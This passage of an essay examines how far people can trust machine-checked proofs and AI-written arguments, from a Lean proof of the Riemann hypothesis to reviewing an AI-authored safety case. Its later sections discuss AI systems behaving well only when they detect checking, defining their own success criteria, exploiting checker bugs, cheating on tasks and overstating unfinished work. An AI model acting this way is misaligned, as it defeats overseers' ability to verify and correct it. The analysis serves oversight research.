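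Definitions can also be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of yet. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners minus edges plus faces always equals 2. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). Mathematicians needed about a century of such counterexamples to settle on a definition of the solids Euler had in mind. A kernel would have checked a proof against whichever definition it was given.

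People also need to know what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and declare new axioms, which could include the theorem they are supposed to be proving. Lean can also list every axiom and placeholder that a finished proof depends on, so these assumptions are easy to check if somebody asks for the list.

A large library can contain a theorem that has the right name but whose statement differs slightly from the intended one. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, one member recalled that people quickly found ways to cheat a proposed system for recording verified proofs on a blockchain. One protection is to put the intended statement in a short separate file and use a program, such as Lean's Comparator, to confirm that the library proves exactly that statement.

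On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a proof. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? He didn't ask whether the formal proof matches a proof written in ordinary language, which matters when people read the written version and assume Lean has checked it.

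### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula that goes back to Gauss gives 78,627 primes below a million, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error there can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit applies however far one counts.

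Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. A person reading one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need nearly 23 years. Alpöge had chosen the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admitted to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Nobody, including its author, could vouch for the proof by having read and understood it.

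The statement was much easier to check than the proof. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point.

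Even a one-line statement takes some expertise to judge, but the experts had judged this one before there was a proof. Mathematicians can also test a formal statement afterwards. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis could be derived from the new theorem.

Sutherland began checking the code on the day of the announcement, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All 175,187 files compiled. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the copy of Mathlib that they used was identical to the official one. Several programs then checked the steps. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results as they stood that evening:

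| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust | accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, a new checker | accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | gave no verdict |
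| Lean's kernel on the whole proof at once | still running |

The older versions gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one type of definition in the proof, which is different from finding an error.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps, so the result didn't depend on Sutherland's machine or on Claude Code. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib. Lean's official kernel had also checked the raw file, which contains no runnable code and so couldn't interfere with the checkers.

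The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks cover four more theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. News reports called this version the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians also use that name for conjectures about many other functions, which the proof doesn't address.

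On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 900-page draft of another proof appeared, written by Alessandro Maria Masullo without AI. Within a day, mathematicians had accepted the proof Alpöge announced, although nobody could read its 17 million lines. When the newsletter Understanding AI covered both proofs the following week, mathematicians were still working out whether Masullo's 900 pages of ordinary mathematics were right.

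### What remains unread

There is less to understand in the proof than its 17 million lines suggest. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in a post quoted by Business Standard, where he also said that his figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version had been a joke. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that by 29 November an unnamed team had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that this version also passed. At ten seconds a line, it would take about five working weeks to read.

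AI-written proofs often contain a lot of waste, which makes a reduction that large less surprising. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof, and these proofs had made 31% of the savings available in this way, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of the AI-written proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% for Mathlib.

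A proof's line count is a poor guide to how much mathematics it contains. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, Alpöge's original would correspond to about 8,100 pages of mathematics and the short version to about 36, although both prove the same theorem.

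Someone who read every line also wouldn't learn why the proof works. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had said no human yet fully understood it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) mentions a draft explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which was the main help so far in understanding the proof.

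In August, Claude had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, where Riemann conjectured they all lie. For that proof, by contrast, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, study the argument while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. People could therefore discuss the ideas as well as rely on the Lean check.

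### When the written proof is a different proof

OpenAI published a paper and Lean code when it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous problem is whether these equations can break down by producing an infinite value from a smooth start. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down this way, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran their own checkers on the code and it passed.

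Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the paper and the code don't contain the same proof. In their school-level example of how this can happen, someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 by factoring it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong, because when x is 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product of the factors equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and the code compiled. Someone told only that Lean had accepted the proof would think the original argument was sound.

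In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. For the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. These differences don't affect the final Lean theorem, which depends only on what the code proves. But a mathematician who took the stronger lemma from the paper would be relying on a result that no machine had checked. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the lemma is false.

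Their explanation is that if the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result, an AI system can revise its translation until it passes, with no reward for staying close to the written argument. When the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the code back into English doesn't solve this, because someone still has to compare the new text with the code and with the original paper.

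Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program halts. That rules out a program that resolves them correctly in every text. Resolving them in a particular 166-page paper may still be feasible, and Bastounis and colleagues did a small part of that themselves with Astra's help.

Many people also misunderstood what the theorem established. The proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force, although the official problem allows both.

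### An audit of ten proofs

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 expert reports on ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, each with a paper and a Lean proof. It distinguishes between the statement that Lean accepted, the theorem in the accompanying paper, and the achievement described in the announcement, which are easy to confuse. Further checking did not confirm any serious error reported in a main result.

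Some of the remaining doubts are about what the announcement claimed. Reviewers of a result about the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, thought the proof was very likely right but that some of its general methods were already well known. Lean can't determine whether a proof's methods are new.

Other doubts concern the written proofs. Two reviewers read the paper on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry. Neither found an error, but one asked for major revisions because the paper skipped too much for a reader to check it. Lean had accepted a formal version of the main result. As the Navier–Stokes case shows, Lean's acceptance is good evidence for the theorem but not for the steps in the paper.

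One review mistakenly objected to a formula in a paper on quantum information. The objection was plausible, and the reviewers had a counterexample. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success, so the counterexample refuted a formula that wasn't in the paper. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the original.

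The audit is partly reassuring. Three of the ten results had only one report each, and many reports checked only parts of a proof. Sienicki and Sienicki also wrote the corrected report on the quantum paper, so they weren't fully independent judges of the reviewing.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but in July 2026 both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted a supposed disproof. The disproof relied on software faults that developers have since fixed, and the release notes of Lean (2026) date a kernel repair to 28 July.

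The usual defence of machine checking is that people have written kernels separately, in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this argument for believing the Riemann proof. Separate kernels protect well against accidents, but the disproof shows that a false proof can get past two of them. DeMillo and Lipton stress how far the damage could spread, since in ordinary logic a single false statement can be used to prove anything. One that entered a shared library could support any number of false theorems.

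Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, gives a calmer account. For years, people found very few serious faults in Lean's kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants spiked briefly. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. His experience, as of December, can't rule out such an attempt by a system trained to get proofs accepted.

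The Lean developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers and by improving Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. A public comparison now includes 36 of them. Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with its own proof of correctness. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. The proof covers both flaws in Lean's logic and bugs in con-leche's code. Con-leche was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

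DeMillo and Lipton aren't satisfied with any form of machine checking. They argue that a checker also depends on a compiler and an operating system that other people wrote, so there is always something left to trust. They also predict that for truly interesting theorems, arguments over definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about as interesting as theorems get, contradicts this prediction because it passed within a day.

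### Whether an unread proof is still a proof

Long before Lean existed, philosophers argued about proofs that no human could read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check, and no person could repeat this work by hand.

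In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded that mathematicians expect to be able to *survey* a proof, which means to go through it from beginning to end and check each step themselves. They can't survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. They accept it because a computer running a particular program printed a particular result, and such machines are reliable. Tymoczko concluded that this part of the proof is the report of an experiment, so we know the four-colour theorem partly through empirical evidence, as we know things in physics, and that anyone who calls it a theorem has changed what "proof" means.

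Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, a genius called Simon, begins to announce that he has verified certain lemmas whose proofs are too long to print. His colleagues trust him, and after a while "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. He thought we have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon.

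Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On his view, a computer extends our ability to check proofs without changing what they are, much as pencil and paper did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted more of Tymoczko's description but denied that anything had changed. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on his own reliability at arithmetic, which is also a matter of experience, so if that makes a proof empirical, many older proofs were empirical too.

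Detlefsen and Luker seem right that the difference is one of degree. The referees who were 99% sure of the Kepler proof had done something like an experiment, in which twelve experts looked for an error for four years and found none. Few people would now call this better evidence than a run of Lean's kernel.

Claude resembles Simon, but mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis because small, old-fashioned programs had checked the steps, not because Claude said it was true. They therefore have to survey only the one-line statement and the checker, both far shorter than the proof. This is a great improvement on 1976, when the program had been written specially for the problem. But a checker short enough to read can still be wrong. People had been able to read Lean's kernel for years before the faults of 2026 came to light.

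Running several kernels doesn't refute Tymoczko, because repeating an experiment in different laboratories makes the result more certain but still experimental. A checker with its own correctness proof comes closer. It splits his worry into two questions, whether the program's acceptance would mean that the theorem is true and whether a machine really ran the program and got that result. The proof of con-leche answers the first mathematically, although somebody has to check that proof too. The second is still a question about machines, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the run in minutes. This doesn't settle whether the need for trust can ever be removed, or whether mathematicians should be content with a proof they don't understand.

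### Why the safety case has no formal statement

The team reviewing the 400-page case would like a machine-checked proof that the change in training is safe. They would first have to state formally in Lean what "safe" means. "The successor will not do serious harm in any situation it meets" contains at least three terms to define. The successor is the easiest, since a trained model is a long list of numbers with fixed rules for calculating its output. But there is no agreed definition of serious harm, or of the situations the model will meet.

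Suppose the AI system that wrote the case defines a "situation" as any of the 50,000 prompts in the company's tests, and "serious harm" as any output that a certain filter flags. In principle, Lean could then certify that the successor never does serious harm, and every kernel would accept the proof, but the team would learn nothing it couldn't have learned from the test results. The system under review would be choosing what it had to prove, whereas other people had written the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, and mathematicians knew what ought to follow from it.

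The team could instead leave "harm" undefined and state assumptions about it in the case, for example that a model which passes a set of honesty tests will not deceive its users. In Lean, each assumption would be an axiom. The Riemann proof needs only three axioms, which most mathematicians readily accept. A safety case might need dozens, and the reviewers disagree about whether they are true. An AI system told to keep working until the code compiles could also add or strengthen an assumption wherever the written argument has a gap, as Astra changed the factors in the school-level proof. A reviewer who read only the prose wouldn't notice the change.

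Writing the argument in Lean could still be worthwhile. The team would have to define the two meanings of "reliable" in the case, consistent and harmless, separately, and Lean would reject the step from one to the other without a proof or an extra axiom. A list of the axioms would also show the team everything the conclusion depends on, which 400 pages of prose may not.

Lean would be most useful for the chapter that derives a mathematical limit on how far training can shift the model's behaviour. The chapter's terms have exact definitions, and Lean's kernel could check every line of the derivation more reliably than a mathematician. But the derivation also makes assumptions about the training run, such as the size of each update and the source of the data. To check those, someone has to examine what the company's computers did.

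## When acceptance rests on trust

An engineer who wants to check what her company's computers did will probably start with the logs. To believe them, she has to rely on the program that wrote them and on whoever maintains it. She could test the program, but only with other programs. A colleague could repeat her work, but then the team would be relying on him. Each check depends on a person or program that would also need checking. Nobody can keep checking forever, so every chain of checks ends in something that people trust without checking.

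This regress argument applies even to someone working alone, who trusts his own memory and eyesight. Coliva (2025) argues in *Hinge trust* that trust is more basic than distrust, and connects it with hinge epistemology, the view that all inquiry depends on unchecked assumptions, as a door depends on its hinges. It is hard to see how the engineer could doubt one log without trusting some other record that contradicts it.

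Even if people must always trust something, they can choose something smaller, better tested or out of the AI system's reach. Mathematicians do this when they rely on a short checking program instead of the AI system that wrote a proof, although two such programs did accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Being able to choose what to trust doesn't defeat the regress argument, but it makes the argument matter less than it seems to.

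A small device can help with part of the safety case. If a separate machine records every experiment and the AI system can't write to it, the team no longer has to trust the system's table of results. But the team can't use such a device to determine whether the successor behaved well only because it recognised the tests. They could ask another AI model, but it would be as hard to inspect as the first, and its makers would have tested it mainly on questions with known answers. For such questions, the team has to rely on a judgement it can't assess, as people do when they consult an expert.

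### Relying on experts without knowing their reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig defends this kind of reliance. A layperson may be unable to do the expert's research, judge the evidence or even understand it. Hardwig himself believed in relativity, but after struggling with freshman calculus he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for it. He argues that a layperson can still have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons, and that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because nobody can check more than a tiny part of what is known. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder beliefs than people who deferred to experts.

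Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper in which 99 authors measured how often a beam of high-energy light produced a certain kind of particle. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more on its share. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper was arrived at. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any of its members.

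He also gives a version of the regress, in which asking other experts about an expert only extends your reliance on experts. The chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, many people each had some of the evidence. If AI agents ran the experiments, analysed them and wrote the 400 pages, parts of the chain may not end with a human.

Hardwig's layperson also has help that an overseer may lack. He can refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or biased, and Hardwig thinks a biased expert's peers will detect the bias because they can test his arguments. But those able to test an AI system's arguments may be mostly other AI systems.

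Hardwig claims that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for what he says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems right, because if an expert is more likely to say something when it is true than when it is false, her saying it is evidence that it is true. The larger this difference is, the stronger the evidence, and the layperson needs some way to estimate it.

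### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how a novice can, without becoming an expert, choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider each expert's arguments, interests and track record, whether other experts agree, and what qualified judges think of the expert. Each of these helps less, or only under certain conditions, when the expert is an AI system that can argue well for anything.

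A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments can still see how well each expert answers the other. If one answers every objection and the other can't, Goldman thinks the novice can treat this as inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. Such evidence is worthless for a system that argues equally well whether it is right or wrong. It can regain some value when two equally skilled systems debate, but only if the truth is easier to defend.

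**Agreement.** Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose one expert accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A novice who starts at 50% confidence in a claim should move to 90% when this expert accepts it. If a second expert has the same record and makes her mistakes independently, her agreement should raise the novice's confidence to almost 99%. If she only repeats whatever the first expert says, the novice should stay at 90%, even though her record is as good as his. The same holds if she follows the first expert only 80% of the time, provided she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement adds evidence only if she is less likely to agree when he is wrong. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so a thousand of them giving the same answer should count for little more than one.

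**Ratings.** AI systems have benchmark scores and evaluators' reports instead of degrees. You can infer a lot from a degree because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who passed an advanced exam can usually do the easy exercises. AI abilities are less even. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that models can do very well on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on closely related ones. Good ratings still help if the evaluators tested the system on the kind of work in question and didn't rely on its own account of its abilities.

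**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but its developer has products to sell, and training on reviewers' approval favours whatever they like to read. A safety case is supposed to settle, among other things, whether the system has aims of its own. Finding no signs of bias offers little reassurance, though finding some is a reason to trust the system less.

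Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. A system can't make an eclipse happen by arguing for it, so track records remain more reliable than the other kinds of evidence. However, the novice needs enough outcomes that he can recognise.

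### When to defer to an AI system

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of how much weight such a record should carry. On the *preemptive* view, if an AI system is reliably better than you at some kind of question, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because adding them to it can only make you less accurate. On the *total evidence* view, which Lange favours, you should weigh the verdict as one strong reason alongside your own.

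Suppose a system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, a reviewer is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is still right 89% of the time, so she should side with it, as the preemptive view recommends. But they disagree on only 32% of the questions, and those contain 70% of the system's errors. If she still forms her own judgement, she can use the disagreements to see where a more thorough check would be most useful. She should probably write her judgement down before she sees the system's answer, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers tended to drift towards those answers.

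Lange's rule is to defer by default to a system that has shown itself to be reliable, but to stop or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There are signs of bias or of recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent information that the system plausibly did not consider.

According to Lange, few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. A system assessing its own successor's safety would probably fall under the first exception, because there is no tested record for that task. The other three exceptions require users to notice when something is wrong. Lange thinks the total evidence view helps people keep that skill, which they could lose if they always deferred.

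Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone doesn't justify relying on an AI system. The system must also communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and challenge the basis of its answers, and respect users as people with knowledge of their own. The requirement that users can inspect and challenge answers is a problem for an overseer who can't follow the reasoning. Taken strictly, it would rule out relying on many of the arguments that scalable oversight is meant to handle, unless the system can also supply something the overseer can check, such as a formal proof.

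*Reliabilism* is less demanding. In 1979 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. People trust a thermometer on this basis without knowing any physics. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI, that a system's outputs are justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand truth. For a system to be trusted, though, Marchal, Chan and colleagues also want it to be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong, and intellectually virtuous.

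The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. The man comes to believe that the president is in New York. He is right, but the belief seems irrational from his own perspective. An overseer who accepted every answer from a dependable model without evidence that it was dependable would be in the same position. Karnatak and colleagues describe an account by Andrea Ferrario that helps by requiring people to assess the system's trustworthiness with a reliable method. This requirement seems sensible, but it brings back the regress, because someone must then find out whether the method is reliable.

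It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. The same model might be right on 99% of school mathematics problems, 90% of all questions people ask it, and an unknown share of arguments about its successor. Each rate corresponds to a different description of the process that produced an answer, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the *generality problem*. An overseer who relies on a track record has to decide which answers to count.

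### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a team checks 300 of an AI system's answers and finds no errors. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives a quick estimate of this limit.) But an error rate of 1% would mean about 100 errors in the next 10,000 answers. The real number may be zero, but 300 checks can't show that. Even a system that errs once in 200 answers has a 22% chance of making no errors in 300.

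To lower the limit to one error in 10,000, the team would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding a mistake. Decisions about whole AI systems are rarely that numerous. If a company approved ten generations of agents in a row and none caused a disaster, the same calculation would show only that the risk per approval was below about 26%.

The team also has to recognise errors when it sees them. If it misses half of them, the limit of 1% becomes 2%.

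More importantly, the calculation assumes that the checked answers are a random sample of all the answers. In practice, people check the answers they know how to judge. Suppose the team can judge 9,000 of the next 10,000 answers but not the other 1,000. If all 300 checked answers were of the kind the team can judge, they provide no evidence about the other 1,000. Those could all be wrong, which would make the overall error rate at least 10%.

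The calculation also fails if the system can detect when someone is checking. A system that is careful only when checked will build up a clean record however it behaves the rest of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model might have learned that certain kinds of prompts are marked more strictly. The team can make this harder by collecting all the answers before choosing which to check. That helps if the system relies on signs of an inspection, but not if it can recognise the kind of question that people are able to check.

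A track record also applies only to the system that earned it. The agents that wrote the 400-page case may have been right for a year, but the successor came from a different training run, and the case is about changes in training.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

An overseer who can't get a longer record can add more checkers. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of flawed arguments. If they fail independently, they will both miss only 0.25% of them. But if they share all their blind spots, the second checker will catch nothing the first missed, and the rate will stay at 5%.

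Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each checker misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent checkers and 1 for identical ones), the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses have a correlation of only 0.21, both miss the same error about 1.25% of the time. This is five times the 0.25% rate for independent checkers.

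The figure of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. It is the average correlation between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten AI models, and it covers all their errors, not only missed flaws. The researchers calculate that the ten together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for this is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

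Choosing better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which could explain part of this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so they don't seem to explain the trend. As models improve, people have more reason to let them do the checking, but a second model becomes less likely to catch what the first one missed.

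Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster specialised models at marking work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, even when they put more effort into each judgement. Some of these may not have been errors in the ordinary sense, because the study counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from the human raters' labels, and the raters may have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves.

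A mediocre checker that makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than a second excellent one. If a model misses 5% of flaws and an independent checker misses 20%, together they miss 1%, compared with 1.25% for the two good checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.21. A rerun of an experiment, a simple statistical test or a person from another field might serve as the independent checker. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers before deciding how to combine their votes.

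Even a carefully measured correlation between judges' errors can change. Training a system to satisfy a panel of ten judges favours the errors they all miss, so the judges will fail together more often than they did in the test.

### Handing alignment research to AI systems

People who want AI agents to take over alignment research don't generally claim that humans can judge every argument about alignment. One version of the plan is to train the agents mostly on tasks whose answers people can check, then train them to revise their views on harder questions as the most reasonable people would. If an agent has no hidden aims, seems competent and keeps these habits over a long stretch of work, its conclusions should be about as good as the ones humans would have reached with much more time. Carlsmith thinks such a plan could fail in many ways but has a real chance of working.

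Critics ask why good work on questions that people can check should carry over to questions they can't. This is the sampling problem that also affects track records. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute give the example of a developer who wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can score such designs directly, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting the results of bad tests. To find out how well its skill carries over, the developer would have to judge the experiments it designs, which nobody can do directly.

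The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides. Besides the cheating on impossible coding tasks, Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written proofs that were convincing but false, and agents that made unfinished work sound better than it was. They also say that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, and that misaligned models can often be identified because they state their intentions. Agents can already do useful work on alignment when people have defined a measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems when agents begin to devise the measures too, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

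Their most distinctive argument is that a body of research can mislead even if every paper in it is sound. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next generation isn't scheming, and all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

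Some of these connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others might become visible only when something changes. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next generation of models learned to do this, they would all fail at once.

Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what the whole body of research found, and scoring them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would give people much less to read. But the score would measure only whether the new studies agree with the original research, so a faithful summary of mistaken research would score well.

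Supporters can fairly reply that human researchers also share assumptions, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect AI research to be worse, because agents may share their weights, training data and reward signals. Human researchers differ in their education and rivalries in ways that copies of one model don't. Supporters are also comparing the agents with human researchers who have plenty of time, and a company that wants a decision within days may have neither the researchers nor the time.

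The case for delegation is strongest where mistakes are soon noticed, as in much of the coding and in experiments that someone else can rerun. It is weakest for the overall verdict on the next generation of AI systems, which has no comparable track record and where the available checkers may share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues propose building a track record on substitute tasks. Non-experts could use AI help to judge questions that an expert can already settle, or agents could continue real research projects from early notes, provided the projects finished too recently to be in the agents' training data. Such a record would be better evidence than a benchmark score, but it would cover only questions that somebody had managed to answer.

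## Whether a correct justification is enough

Imagine that the team reviewing the 400-page case gets a perfect checker, which confirms that every statement in the case is true and that every step supports the next as strongly as claimed. It would be natural to approve the change in training. That decision would rest on three premises:

1. The justification is correct.
2. Its conclusion is what the overseer needs to know.
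3. Nothing that the AI system knows and left out would change the decision.

If all three are true, the overseer may act on the answer. The perfect checker establishes only the first.

The second premise can fail in ordinary prose as well as in Lean, where a formal statement can differ from the intended claim. Suppose the case proves that the successor is no more likely than the current model to write harmful text. Unlike the current model, the successor will also be able to run code on the company's servers, so the team needs to know about more than the text it writes. Or the case might correctly show that the change is 95% likely to be safe when the team requires 99.9%. Reviewers can catch most such failures with little effort by writing down what they need to know before they open the case, then comparing it with the case's conclusion.

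The third premise is harder to check because it concerns facts that aren't in the document. The reviewers won't find out what the system left out by reading the 400 pages more carefully.

### Five passes out of twenty

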